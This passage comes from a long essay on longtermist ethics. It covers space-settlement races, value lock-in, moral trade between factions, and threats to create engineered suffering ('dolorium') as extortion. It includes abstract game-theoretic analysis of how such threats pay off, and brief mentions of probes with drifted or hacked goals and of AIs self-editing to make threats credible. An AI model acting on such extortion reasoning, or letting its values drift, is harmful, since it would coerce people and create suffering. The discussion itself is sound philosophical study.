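The race may also waste less than Hanson's title suggests. In *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg (2018) calculates that the mass and energy of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light. Beyond some speed, dust and radiation destroy a probe however much fuel its owners have. Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not use up a significant share of what it reaches. He makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the speed limit, because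 each further probe improves the chance of arriving first and they could use up any amount of matter on more probes.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In his September 2012 essay, Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time from neighbouring parts of an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand, and they produce little welfare or even cause misery.

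Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can behave like Locusts first. They race to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then use their resources for happiness. Their probes carry one additional thing, the instruction to do this. A probe already needs an AI to guide it, maps of the sky and a vast library of technology, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its stored data. The engines, shielding and factory equipment may weigh far more than the memory. Shulman therefore suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion:

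10,000,000,000 light-years × 10^−12 = 0.01 light-years

The Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days behind the Locusts after a journey of ten billion years. A collision with a meteorite or an awkward gap between stars would matter far more than that delay.

In an endless universe, the four-day delay would eventually grow long enough for the faster probes to surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space keeps the most distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg puts the limit at 4.71 billion parsecs (about 15 billion light-years) for a traveller at the speed of light. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) adds that in about 100 billion years, our small group of galaxies will probably be entirely separate from the neighbouring Virgo supercluster. Each group held together by gravity will become an "island universe" that no faster civilisation from outside can enter.

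The instruction also has to survive all that copying. Unlike animals, which mutate in every generation, a probe can compare several stored copies of its program and correct any errors. Error correction answers only part of Bostrom's worry, since he expects minds to change through learning as well. Shulman suggests that the instruction could simply be for settlers to obey orders that arrive after the frontier has passed, which would leave each probe less to work out for itself.

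In a comment on the essay, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share of the resources that the race did not use up. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else, then stop once they had fallen too far behind to matter, which he said takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

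Hanson also pointed to his 2008 chapter, where he argues that selection at the frontier only weakly opposes leaving a few colonists behind at each oasis. The first to develop an oasis could hold it indefinitely, because conquering it would take more resources than it was worth. Long after the frontier had passed, the character of a region would depend on what these few colonists happened to want, and Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary". This is good news for anyone who hopes to make hedonium, because competition would not determine what the colonists do with their oasis.

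The outcome depends heavily on how many generations the race lasts. If settlers hop 10 light-years at a time, crossing the Milky Way takes about 10,000 generations, and even a 1% advantage per generation would leave almost no one but Locusts. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, instead proposes sending probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe's descendants would settle the stars. With only two rounds of launches, the same advantage would put the Locusts about 2% ahead of the Eudaimonians. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. If he is right, there will be many more rounds and selection will be much stronger.

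Even settlers who win their share may be unable to use it well. Shulman accepts that the need for defence could disrupt very long-term plans, such as saving energy until the universe is colder and the same energy supports more computation. Sandberg estimates that spending resources too early could reduce the computation they support by a factor of 10^30. On that estimate, a faction of hedonists that held half the galaxies but had to use up their energy at once would get almost none of the pleasure it could have had. Sandberg's model is more reassuring because he assumes that settlers can deter invaders by threatening to destroy their resources rather than surrender them.

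### The price of being careful

Jim Buhler, who writes about how competition might shape far-future values, accepts that wanting to create happiness may slow settlers down very little. He thinks wanting to prevent suffering is a much greater handicap, and he calls the result the *upside-focused colonist curse*. His example compares people with "humane values", who want pleasure and object to suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who want pleasure but, unlike classical utilitarians, subtract nothing for suffering.

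Buhler defines a group's *disvalue penalty* as the disvalue it would be responsible for, judged by its own values, if it created as much value as it could. He expresses this as a ratio of disvalue to value. If the fastest expansion causes one unit of suffering for every ten units of value, the humane group's penalty is 1/10 and the positive utilitarians' is zero. A group that gives each unit of suffering twenty times the weight of a unit of value has a penalty of 2, and would rather not expand at all than expand this way. The higher the penalty, the more a group gains by slowing down to find a safer method.

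The Eudaimonians could leave the design of happy minds until after the race. Buhler lists precautions that they could not leave until then:

- **Conflict.** They need a plan for avoiding a terrible war before they meet another civilisation.
- **Suffering in the machinery.** The programs that guide probes or simulate their surroundings might themselves suffer, and they start running at launch.
- **Corrupted goals.** A probe built to make bliss might make agony if its values drifted or a malevolent actor hacked it. People who object to suffering have more to lose from this, so they would spend more on preventing it.

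Buhler adds that people who worry about suffering are often unsure whether anyone should settle space. Some also feel more responsible for suffering they cause than for suffering they fail to prevent. They could join a faster group and argue for caution from within, but he expects the group would push them out if they slowed it down.

Some of these precautions would help any settler. A positive utilitarian also loses everything if her probes start making paperclips, and war could destroy her pleasure machines as easily as anyone else's. Only the extra precautions against suffering count as a handicap. Much of that extra work is design, which takes time before launch but adds little to a probe's weight. But a check that required slower or less efficient programs would remain a handicap throughout the journey.

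Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong the effect is. One reader, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, objected that a civilisation needs tolerance and openness to criticism to keep learning, and that the same habits would improve its morals. But as others in the same discussion pointed out, industrial societies built factory farms while their science advanced rapidly, so a civilisation can evidently keep learning while neglecting the pain of those it excludes from concern.

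### What a thousand years of caution would cost

Suppose a faction wants 1,000 years to make sure that nothing in its probes can suffer. How much it would lose by waiting depends on whether it has a rival and how close that rival is.

With no rival, it loses only the galaxies that slip out of reach while it waits. Sandberg's limit of about 15.4 billion light-years would shrink by roughly 1,000 light-years:

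1,000 ÷ 15,400,000,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10^−8

A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the faction loses about three times this fraction of the volume, or one part in 5 million. It gives up about 4,000 of Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion galaxies. Even if it values every galaxy equally, the pause is worthwhile if it improves the use of the rest by more than 0.00002%.

Now suppose that a rival in the same solar system launches today at 80% of the speed of light. Sandberg shows that a ship which leaves late can still arrive first if the delay is shorter than

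*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

where *L* is the distance, *v*₁ is the speed of the early ship and *v*₂ that of the late one. The table shows how fast the cautious faction's probes would have to be to draw level after a 1,000-year pause, leaving out the expansion of the universe.

| Destination | Distance in light-years | Speed needed, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | Impossible, even at the speed of light |
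| Far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 | 1.1% faster |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 0.03% faster |
| A distant galaxy | 1 billion | 0.00008% faster |

The cautious faction loses everything within 4,000 light-years, because it could not make up the delay even by travelling at the speed of light. To reach distant galaxies first, it seems to need only a slightly better engine, which a thousand years of research might provide. Sandberg therefore thinks that a group whose technology is still improving can have good reason to wait.

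But during those years the rival's settlers would spread up to 800 light-years in every direction. At the density Sandberg uses, 0.004 solar systems' worth of matter per cubic light-year, that volume contains over 8 million times the resources of the cautious faction's home system. The settlers could use those resources to launch faster probes of their own. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years if it went directly, but by harvesting nearby stars first, it gets there in 214. If both sides eventually reach the same speed limit, the one that left first arrives first everywhere, and the cautious faction would probably lose even its own solar system.

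A distant rival is far less dangerous. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any expanding civilisation we could plausibly detect would limit our own expansion to some extent. Two in different parts of the sky could trap us between them. But if we and a rival a billion light-years away both expand at nearly the speed of light, pausing our expansion for 1,000 years moves the eventual border only about 500 light-years towards us.

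A civilisation that acts together therefore loses almost nothing by pausing, but pausing is ruinous for a faction whose neighbours do not wait. Two equal neighbours who both waited would lose about 2,000 galaxies each. They would have to stop anyone who left early, and this gets harder with time. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later and richer ships can overtake an early leaver. Hanson argues that they can't once growth and innovation slow down. In his 1998 email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he estimates that the resources needed to catch someone grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

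### When might the choice become permanent?

Whoever controls the first launches might therefore decide how much pleasure and suffering distant galaxies contain. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this could happen soon. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them for ever. Allocating them by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

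*Lock-in* is an event after which a society's values or institutions can hardly change. MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, because a ruler may be able to change course but never want to. The term applies when history could have gone differently and the effects last for a large part of civilisation's existence.

Institutions could fix values in this way even before anyone left the solar system. A government might train an AGI, an AI system with general abilities at or above human level, to enforce a constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. A ruler might also avoid death by uploading himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. If he also chose his subjects' opinions, he would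 not need to watch them. Ordinary people might edit themselves too, for example to make their faith immune to evidence. A ban on editing hedonic tone, or a law requiring hedonium, could last as long as any other rule that such institutions enforced.

A regime does not need to be able to do all this at the start. Suppose its leaders can secure their power for 10 years, and use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40. After ten steps, they will have ruled for more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and he thinks someone could achieve it today. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

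A common objection is that the effects of present choices will fade. Empires fall, children reject their parents' beliefs, and hardly anything people did 5,000 years ago still has a predictable effect on how good life is. Proponents of this objection often treat extinction as the one exception. MacAskill replies that extinction might mainly change who occupies our part of the universe, since another species on Earth or an alien civilisation could eventually replace us. He also compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably but always comes to rest. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and advanced technology could end all three. A reader of his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argues more simply that values change largely because technology, the economy and the population change, so values should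 change more slowly when those slow down.

The roulette comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives less reason to expect change to stop soon. We expect a roulette wheel to slow down because we have seen it happen, and we have no such experience of a civilisation running out of things to invent. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defenders until someone found a way past them. Hanson suspects that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources even if they could not capture it. Early owners would then be less secure than the argument requires. The timing is also uncertain. MacAskill's case for lock-in this century relies heavily on forecasts such as his estimate that there is an over one in three chance of an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI, beginning within ten years.

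Even if the future does become fixed, it may be impossible to tell today which actions would make it a good one. MacAskill considers this doubt about tractability the strongest argument against working to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

Other critics accept the forecast but object to the outcome. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 LessWrong post, responds to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AGI turns into permanent property rights over the stars, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The post rates this future as better than at least 95% of expected futures, but argues that nobody should treat it as an acceptable default. If such rights also covered the design of minds, the amount of suffering in a galaxy might depend on who owned which shares in the 2030s.

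Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting grabs for resources beyond Earth. *How to make the future better*, a LessWrong post, would seek international agreement that the Outer Space Treaty makes "seizers keepers" illegal. The arithmetic above supports delay, provided that everyone waits. But whoever enforces the delay would control every launch site, and might use that power to settle the question of pleasure and suffering permanently. A ban with a fixed end date would require less power than Bostrom's singleton, but its enforcers would still need to be able to stop any ship that left early.

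## Could factions with opposed aims share the future, or would they threaten one another?

Stopping every ship that leaves early would take much less force if the factions wanted to wait. They might want to if they expected to agree eventually about what to fill the galaxies with, or if each could get most of what it wanted by bargaining. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is unlikely and bargaining more promising, but they fear that threats could destroy most of the gains from bargaining.

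### Would reflection bring factions to one view?

Reflection alone would produce a near-best future only if most people with power reached the right view of what makes a future good and wanted to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected this to happen. They thought even a dictator, under the right conditions, would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

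People already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, largely because these are useful for almost any aim. This is one reason for optimism, but the agreement might weaken once engineers can design minds and pursue each aim directly. A hedonist's improvements to a life might bring it closer to a uniform state of bliss with fewer and fewer desires, and each improvement could make the life worse by a preference theorist's standards.

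People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A faction with a galaxy to itself would have no neighbours pressing it to conform.

More reflection could even drive people apart. Two friends who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so it would be 100 times as large after 10,000 years as after one year. However, they assume that nothing pulls the views towards the same place, and optimists about convergence dispute this.

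If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, they could pull people towards the same values. But people might find the truth alien and avoid learning it, or learn it and carry on as before. If there are no such facts, people who start with different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting have no obvious reason to reach the same view. To want the same future, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experience is best. If only a few experiences produce close to the most value possible per unit of energy, two hedonists with slightly different designs might each think the other was wasting most of a galaxy's energy.

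Past moral progress is limited evidence too, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital workers that never complain, whatever their condition.

### What might pull views together

Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle that. With advanced AI, a person might run billions of simulations of herself, each reflecting for millions of years, but she would still have to want to follow their advice. She may well buy her partner a birthday present even if she suspects that, after countless years of reflection, she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger.

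Wealth might make people more generous. Selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than the wish to help others, so someone rich enough could spend nearly everything on others even if she cared about them only a little. Billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. They probably reinvest most of that income, though, and Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that giving makes up 20–50% of what they actually spend. But very rich people could find selfish uses for any amount of wealth, such as collecting galaxies or making more copies of themselves.

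In a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD suggested that the few people who seek the truth about ethics could gradually persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones, even among excellent reasoners. OscarD thought it unlikely that true ideas would be less popular than false ones, and hoped that simple, catchy theories might at least come close to a messy truth.

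Hedonists have their own reason to expect convergence. Goodness may be a quality that a mind perceives directly in its own experiences, as people seem to perceive pain. Humans, aliens and AIs who tried intense bliss would then all tend to conclude that it was good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit, but warn against being at all confident in it. The best experiences may be so alien that no human could have them and remain human. Trying bliss also wouldn't convert objective list theorists, who already count pleasure as one good among several.

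*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay assumes people would discover moral truths by reflecting. If they rely on a moral sense instead, AI advisers that lack one could mislead them. Editing people might also interfere with that sense, for instance if their horror at torture depends on their own capacity for pain.

A faction that expects no agreement may conclude that it should seize as much power as it can. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this with the example of someone who has a billionth of all power and expects a future one hundred-millionth as good as the one she would create if she had it all. Multiplying her power a hundredfold could raise that to one millionth. But if wide agreement is possible, the future may already be on course for 10% of its potential, and she could probably do more good by improving it slightly than by gaining power. They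 admit that this argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, whose decisions matter most.

### Trading galaxies

Factions that never agree may still be able to make a *moral trade*, an exchange between sides with different moral views that each considers an improvement. In an example from the essay, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

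The gains from trade could be enormous if one faction cares about places near home and another about total welfare anywhere. Suppose environmentalists care only about preserving the Milky Way, while hedonists value each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. Each faction starts with half of the Milky Way and half of every other galaxy. They then trade, so the environmentalists get the whole Milky Way and the hedonists get all the other galaxies.

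| Faction | Share of its ideal before the trade | Share after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | 50% | 100% |
| Hedonists | 50% | 99.999999995% |

A small minority could do almost as well as the hedonists in this example, because the environmentalists have no use for distant galaxies and might sell them for very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such deals to become easier, because advanced AI could make contracts impossible to break and each faction could have vast numbers of AI delegates looking for bargains.

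If the environmentalists are replaced by objective list theorists who want rich lives in every galaxy, both factions have linear value. Each galaxy that one gains is then a full loss to the other, and swapping galaxies can't raise their combined score above 100%. They can both gain only if they find a use of energy that both value, such as minds that are very blissful and very wise. Whether a hedonist would accept such minds depends, as before, on how efficient hedonium is. If it is 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary minds, she would do far better to keep her half and make hedonium.

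Factions with similar values may have the least to offer each other. Two religious groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't both use the same temple, but either could trade with an environmentalist. Likewise, two hedonist factions with different ideas of the best experience might gain less from trade than a hedonist and an environmentalist would.

Factions that value resources linearly can still trade if they weigh time or risk differently. One that wants to help people alive today could trade its claims on distant galaxies for resources now. Another might accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled, at a large enough discount.

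The worry is that wealth will make linear preferences common. Once people have all the comforts they want, anything else they want is likely to be something they can never have enough of. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one in *N* people is altruistic when the bargaining happens, about ten in *N* people with roughly linear preferences will be. If *N* is 1,000 and everyone starts equally rich, altruists would hold 0.1% of all resources but 1% of those held by people with linear preferences. If everyone else sold their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, altruists might end up with about 1% of those galaxies. The rest would go to people who wanted them for shrines, collections or copies of themselves.

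### When trade fails

Factions can trade only if power is divided among them. If one ruler owns everything, nobody else has anything to offer. OscarD explained why concentrating power this way is bad even if the ruler is no worse than anyone else. Suppose 10% of people hold the right moral view, and that with 10% of the power they could secure half of all possible value through trade. If power is spread evenly, the future is worth 50% of the best one. If a lottery picks one ruler, there is a 10% chance of a perfect future and a 90% chance of one that is, in the worst case, worthless, so the expected value is 10% of the best future. MacAskill confirmed that this was the argument he intended, and OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

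Democracy can also endanger minorities, because a majority can ban what it does not value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly. A majority that found hedonium distasteful might ban it even in galaxies that nobody else wanted.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. Suppose the environmentalists and the hedonists have equal chances of gaining control of everything. Today both would agree that, whoever wins, the environmentalists get the Milky Way and the hedonists get the rest. Each would exchange a 50% chance of its ideal for near certainty. Once the hedonists had won, they would have nothing to gain by giving up the Milky Way. The drawback is that people would make permanent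 deals before thinking much about their values.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that trade matters much, because it helps only if some people, but not all, hold the correct view and have significant power. The objection is fair if there is one correct view and the aim is to satisfy it. But many people are unsure which view is correct, so they have reason to want a future that scores well on most views. Trade would help bring about such a future whichever view turned out to be correct.

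### Paying for other people's cruelty

In a 2012 exchange with readers, Shulman described a way for a minority to improve the total balance of pleasure and suffering that takes fewer resources. If some people enjoy simulations in which minds really suffer, he expected that a "passionate minority" could offset much larger amounts of such suffering by making hedonium. He compared this to buying carbon offsets or Catholic indulgences.

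With the earlier invented figures, offsetting cruelty takes very little energy. If cruel people use 1% of a civilisation's energy to run minds at −10, where ordinary minds would be at +1, they subtract 0.1 from the total. Hedonium that is 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary minds makes up for this with 0.01% of the energy. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of pleasure would need 0.2%. These amounts are small because cruel entertainment produces pain inefficiently, as Shulman noted. If someone made dolorium with 1% of the energy, even a classical utilitarian would need another 1% to offset it.

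The obvious objection to offsetting torture with hedonium is that the victims get nothing, because the pleasure goes to new minds that would otherwise not exist. A successful carbon offset, by contrast, keeps as much carbon dioxide out of the air as a flight puts in, so nobody has to live in a hotter world because of the flight. A classical utilitarian can accept the hedonium offset because she cares only about the total of pleasure minus suffering. Anyone who thinks that a benefit to one person can't make up for the torture of another will see the pleasure as good but the torture as still terrible. Forethought notes that some people think even buying carbon offsets is wrong, though they agree that offsets make the world better.

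The minority might do more for the victims by paying the cruel to stop. Shulman also imagined "perfect actor" programs that would enjoy pretending to be in pain, and a rich minority could supply these for free. Viewers who only wanted a convincing show might accept them, but a sadist who wanted real victims would not.

The victims would be in a stronger position if they could bargain for themselves. A commenter on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) recalled his concern that rights might protect digital minds from harm but would also disempower humans almost at once, because digital minds would far outnumber them. Humans would therefore have a motive to exclude digital minds from the negotiations in which those minds have the most at stake.

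### Threats to make dolorium

Bargaining also gives factions a reason to threaten one another. Each side in a trade is glad that the other exists, but a victim of extortion would be better off if the extorter had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, so Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses.

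Dolorium would be an efficient threat. Suppose a faction makes hedonium with 50 units of energy. A rival has 10 units, which it would normally spend on something the faction considers worthless, and it commits to turning them all into dolorium unless the faction pays. If a unit of energy makes as much pain as pleasure, refusing costs a classical utilitarian 10 units of value. Each unit of energy she hands over costs her one unit of hedonium, so she would pay up to 10, exactly as much energy as the threat would burn. In general, with a moral weight *w* on suffering and a threat that uses *T* units of energy, the most a victim would pay is

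*w* × (*D/H*) × *T*

or everything she has, if that is less. With *D/H* = 1 and *T* = 10, the results are:

| Victim's weight on suffering | Outcome if the rival carries out the threat | Most the victim would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 − 10 = +40 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 − 30 = +20 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 − 200 = −150 | All 50 |

Suppose a classical utilitarian has 50 units, and a rival with 10 threatens her and demands 8. If she gives in, she keeps 42, which is more than the 40 she would have if she refused. But the rival then has 18 units and can make a bigger threat.

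The rival also takes a risk, because carrying out the threat uses its own energy. If it demands 8 units from a classical utilitarian, it gains 8 if she complies and loses 10 if she refuses, so the threat is worth making only if she is more than 56% likely to comply (10 ÷ 18). If it demands all 50 units from the group with a weight of 20, a 17% chance is enough (10 ÷ 60). A rival might therefore threaten a suffering-focused group that refused four times out of five, and after each refusal it would produce the dolorium the group most wanted to prevent.

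Once the victim has refused, the rival has nothing to gain by making dolorium. A human blackmailer might then not bother to carry out the threat, and a victim who expects this has no reason to give in. Digital minds could make more credible threats, since they might edit themselves to want to carry them out. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, suggests that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. The same ability would also help factions to trade, by making honest contracts more reliable.

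The damage from threats depends on how often someone carries them out. Suppose a civilisation would otherwise use all its energy for hedonium, but a share *t* goes to dolorium instead. If *H = D*, the future has 1 − *t*(1 + *w*) of the value it would otherwise have had, because the diverted energy produces no pleasure and adds pain.

| Weight on suffering | Value left when 1% goes to dolorium | Share of dolorium that brings the total to zero |
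|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 20 | 79% | 5% |
| 100 | −1% | 1% |

Forethought gives the results for weights of 1 and 100. The figures are optimistic, since few people expect anyone to turn all the energy into hedonium. If ordinary minds used the energy not used for dolorium, far less dolorium would be enough to cancel out the value of everything else.

The victim of a threat can also lose a great deal even if no one makes any dolorium. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right values would be less willing to make threats, and might hand over most of their resources to others who are more ruthless.

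### Does hedonium attract dolorium?

Hedonic Treader, a commenter on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would rise and fall together. Factions that care only about survival and growth would make little hedonium, and threatening them with dolorium would be pointless. But if powerful factions want hedonium, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to make dolorium. The futures with the most pleasure would then also have the most pain, and the two might largely cancel out.

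The amounts of hedonium and dolorium can rise together without being equal. Suppose one future devotes 0.1% of its energy to hedonium and 0.01% to dolorium, and another devotes 20% and 2%. A classical utilitarian would much prefer the second. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of pleasure would think both futures bad, and the second 200 times as bad as the first, so she might hope that nobody who wanted hedonium ever became powerful.

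The link is also looser than the comment suggests, because a faction can be a target for threats even if it doesn't want hedonium. Strict negative utilitarians see no value in creating bliss, but they would give up almost anything to prevent agony. Most people who hold no ethical theory would also give something up to stop mass torture. A future could therefore contain plenty of dolorium and no hedonium. Vengeful movements might also make dolorium without demanding anything in return.

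Shulman replied by asking, "would threats of supertorture be more common than promises of super-pleasure?" Nobody answered him there. In the example above, the rival could promise to make hedonium with its 10 units instead of threatening to make dolorium. A classical utilitarian would gain 10 units of value from this, so she would hand over up to 10 units of energy, just as she would to avert the threat. But the rival would have to use up its own 10 units to keep the promise, so it could not gain overall. A threat that works requires nothing of the rival beyond making the commitment. Promises are profitable when the two sides value things differently, for instance if the rival's energy is in a distant galaxy where it has little use for it.

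Threats seem to gain more than promises between two factions with linear value. The difference is even greater against a suffering-focused group, because the same 10 units give twenty times as much leverage when used for a threat as when used for a promise. But every potential victim has a reason to help stop extortion, while nobody needs to stop a rival from making people happy. Shulman's question remains open because the answer depends on whether potential victims can organise an effective defence.

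### What could stop threats?

Most countries punish some kinds of blackmail, and their courts recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. But Forethought observes that no legal system rules out every threat that could destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to separate threats from trades. Suppose a factory owner plans to run a million miserable digital workers and offers to stop for a fee. He is offering a trade if he would have run them anyway, but extorting if he came up with the plan only to collect the fee. He may word the offer the same way in both cases, and he could edit himself so that he sincerely wants the factory. Factions that expect to profit from threats also have little reason to accept a law against them, and any law needs someone strong enough to enforce it in distant galaxies.

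A faction could instead adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If rivals are certain that it will refuse, they have nothing to gain by threatening it, and the faction loses nothing by having the policy. That certainty is hard to achieve. A rival may have committed itself before it learned of the policy, or may believe that the faction will give in when the dolorium factory starts up. In the example, the group with a weight of 20 would have to accept an outcome of −150 if it refused. Refusal is therefore less reliable the more a group cares about preventing agony, and most reliable for classical utilitarians, who lose least by it. The policy also does nothing to stop a vengeful movement that isn't demanding anything.

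Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018 that a mind could adopt a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it cares about as much as it cares about suffering. It might come to hate a certain kind of metal sphere. A rival would then threaten to make spheres, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The mind would still have to give in to threats as readily as before, or the rival would go back to threatening to make dolorium. So a surrogate goal could limit the suffering, but the mind would still lose resources by giving in.

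Monitoring might catch dolorium before it did much harm, since making it in large quantities would take a great deal of energy and hardware. Inspectors could measure a site's energy use, but they could not tell from it whether the computers there were suffering or just forecasting the weather, because nobody knows which physical processes produce pain. They would also need access to their rivals' territory. A report of torture from a galaxy millions of light-years away would take millions of years to reach home, and help would take at least as long to arrive. For now, monitoring is the weakest of these defences at long range, though it could help enforce a law within one solar system.

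In a March 2026 comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD worried that separate powers spreading into space might fight, threaten one another and waste resources in a race. OscarD suggested that the United States and China should instead agree to build a joint superintelligence that aims at "the good". A single system would have no rivals within its territory to extort. But if people still disagree about the good after reflection, the two governments would have to decide whose idea of it to use, and everyone else would lose the power to bargain.

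A reader of Forethought's newsletter wondered whether the problem might go away without intervention if there are moral truths, since more intelligent beings should become less overconfident about their own values. That could make some fanatics more cautious, but it would not deter someone who knows torture is wrong and still threatens it to gain resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that very little public writing exists on these defences, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They consider the subject important but have not looked into it closely themselves.

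### How these arguments changed MacAskill's estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These figures are his personal judgements. Most of the optimism comes from trade, since he and Moorhouse still think most people are unlikely to reach the right view and act on it.

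How much preventing threats would help depends on which moral view is correct. If value has an upper limit that applies to good minus bad, and suffering has no great extra weight, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a mostly great future even if some factions carry out threats. If good and bad have separate limits, or suffering weighs heavily, they think a mostly great future is unlikely unless someone prevents such threats. On linear views, where value grows in proportion to resources, preventing threats would not be enough, because factions holding these views would still have little to trade.

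The EA Forum held a week of discussion about the essays in April 2026, announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future if it is as hard to reach as the essays claim, and suggested that it might be wiser to make steady improvements that are likely to last. Moorhouse replied that he hoped both approaches would mostly lead to the same actions, such as avoiding concentrated power.

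Another participant argued that future people may change themselves so much that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse said that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill thought them neither negligible nor very unlikely. He added that some people could be satisfied with little. Someone might need only to have her own region as she wants it and nothing repugnant elsewhere, and she might secure both through trade. But a threatener could easily exploit her concern about what happens elsewhere, by offering to keep a distant galaxy free of torture if she gave something in return.

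*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* goes further and treats the essay as an argument against expecting the future to be good at all. That claims more than the essay supports, since Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly ask how close a good future would come to the best one. But this reading does expose a weakness in the estimate of the future's value. MacAskill says these arguments put the expected value comfortably above 1%, "at least when putting s-risks to the side", which he calls a big caveat. Dolorium made to carry out a threat is one of those risks. Suppose, as a hedonist might, that the best feasible future is all hedonium, and that ours would otherwise achieve 10% of its value. If dolorium is given 4 times the weight of hedonium, the low end of MacAskill's own range, turning 1% of the energy into dolorium would reduce that to about 6%. At 10 times the weight, the high end,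 the future's value would be slightly negative.

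## Would such a future hold more pleasure than suffering?

A future worth only 5% of what it could have been may still be full of happy people, or it may contain so much misery that an empty universe would have been better. MacAskill's estimate mostly leaves out the second possibility. Brauner and Grosse-Holz address it in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, where they ask whether preventing human extinction would increase the total welfare of everyone in the long-term future. Their answer depends mainly on what settlers would do in other star systems, which could hold far more minds than Earth. They conclude that settling space is probably good according to most views that count welfare, but not according to strongly suffering-focused ones.

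### Today's world on other planets

The simplest forecast assumes that settlers take the present mix of humans and animals with them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think humans probably add to total welfare. Most people say they are content, and Americans asked at random moments rated their happiness 65 out of 100 on average. This is only moderate evidence, since people may overrate their own lives and go on living out of fear or duty. Farmed animals probably reduce total welfare. There are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms.

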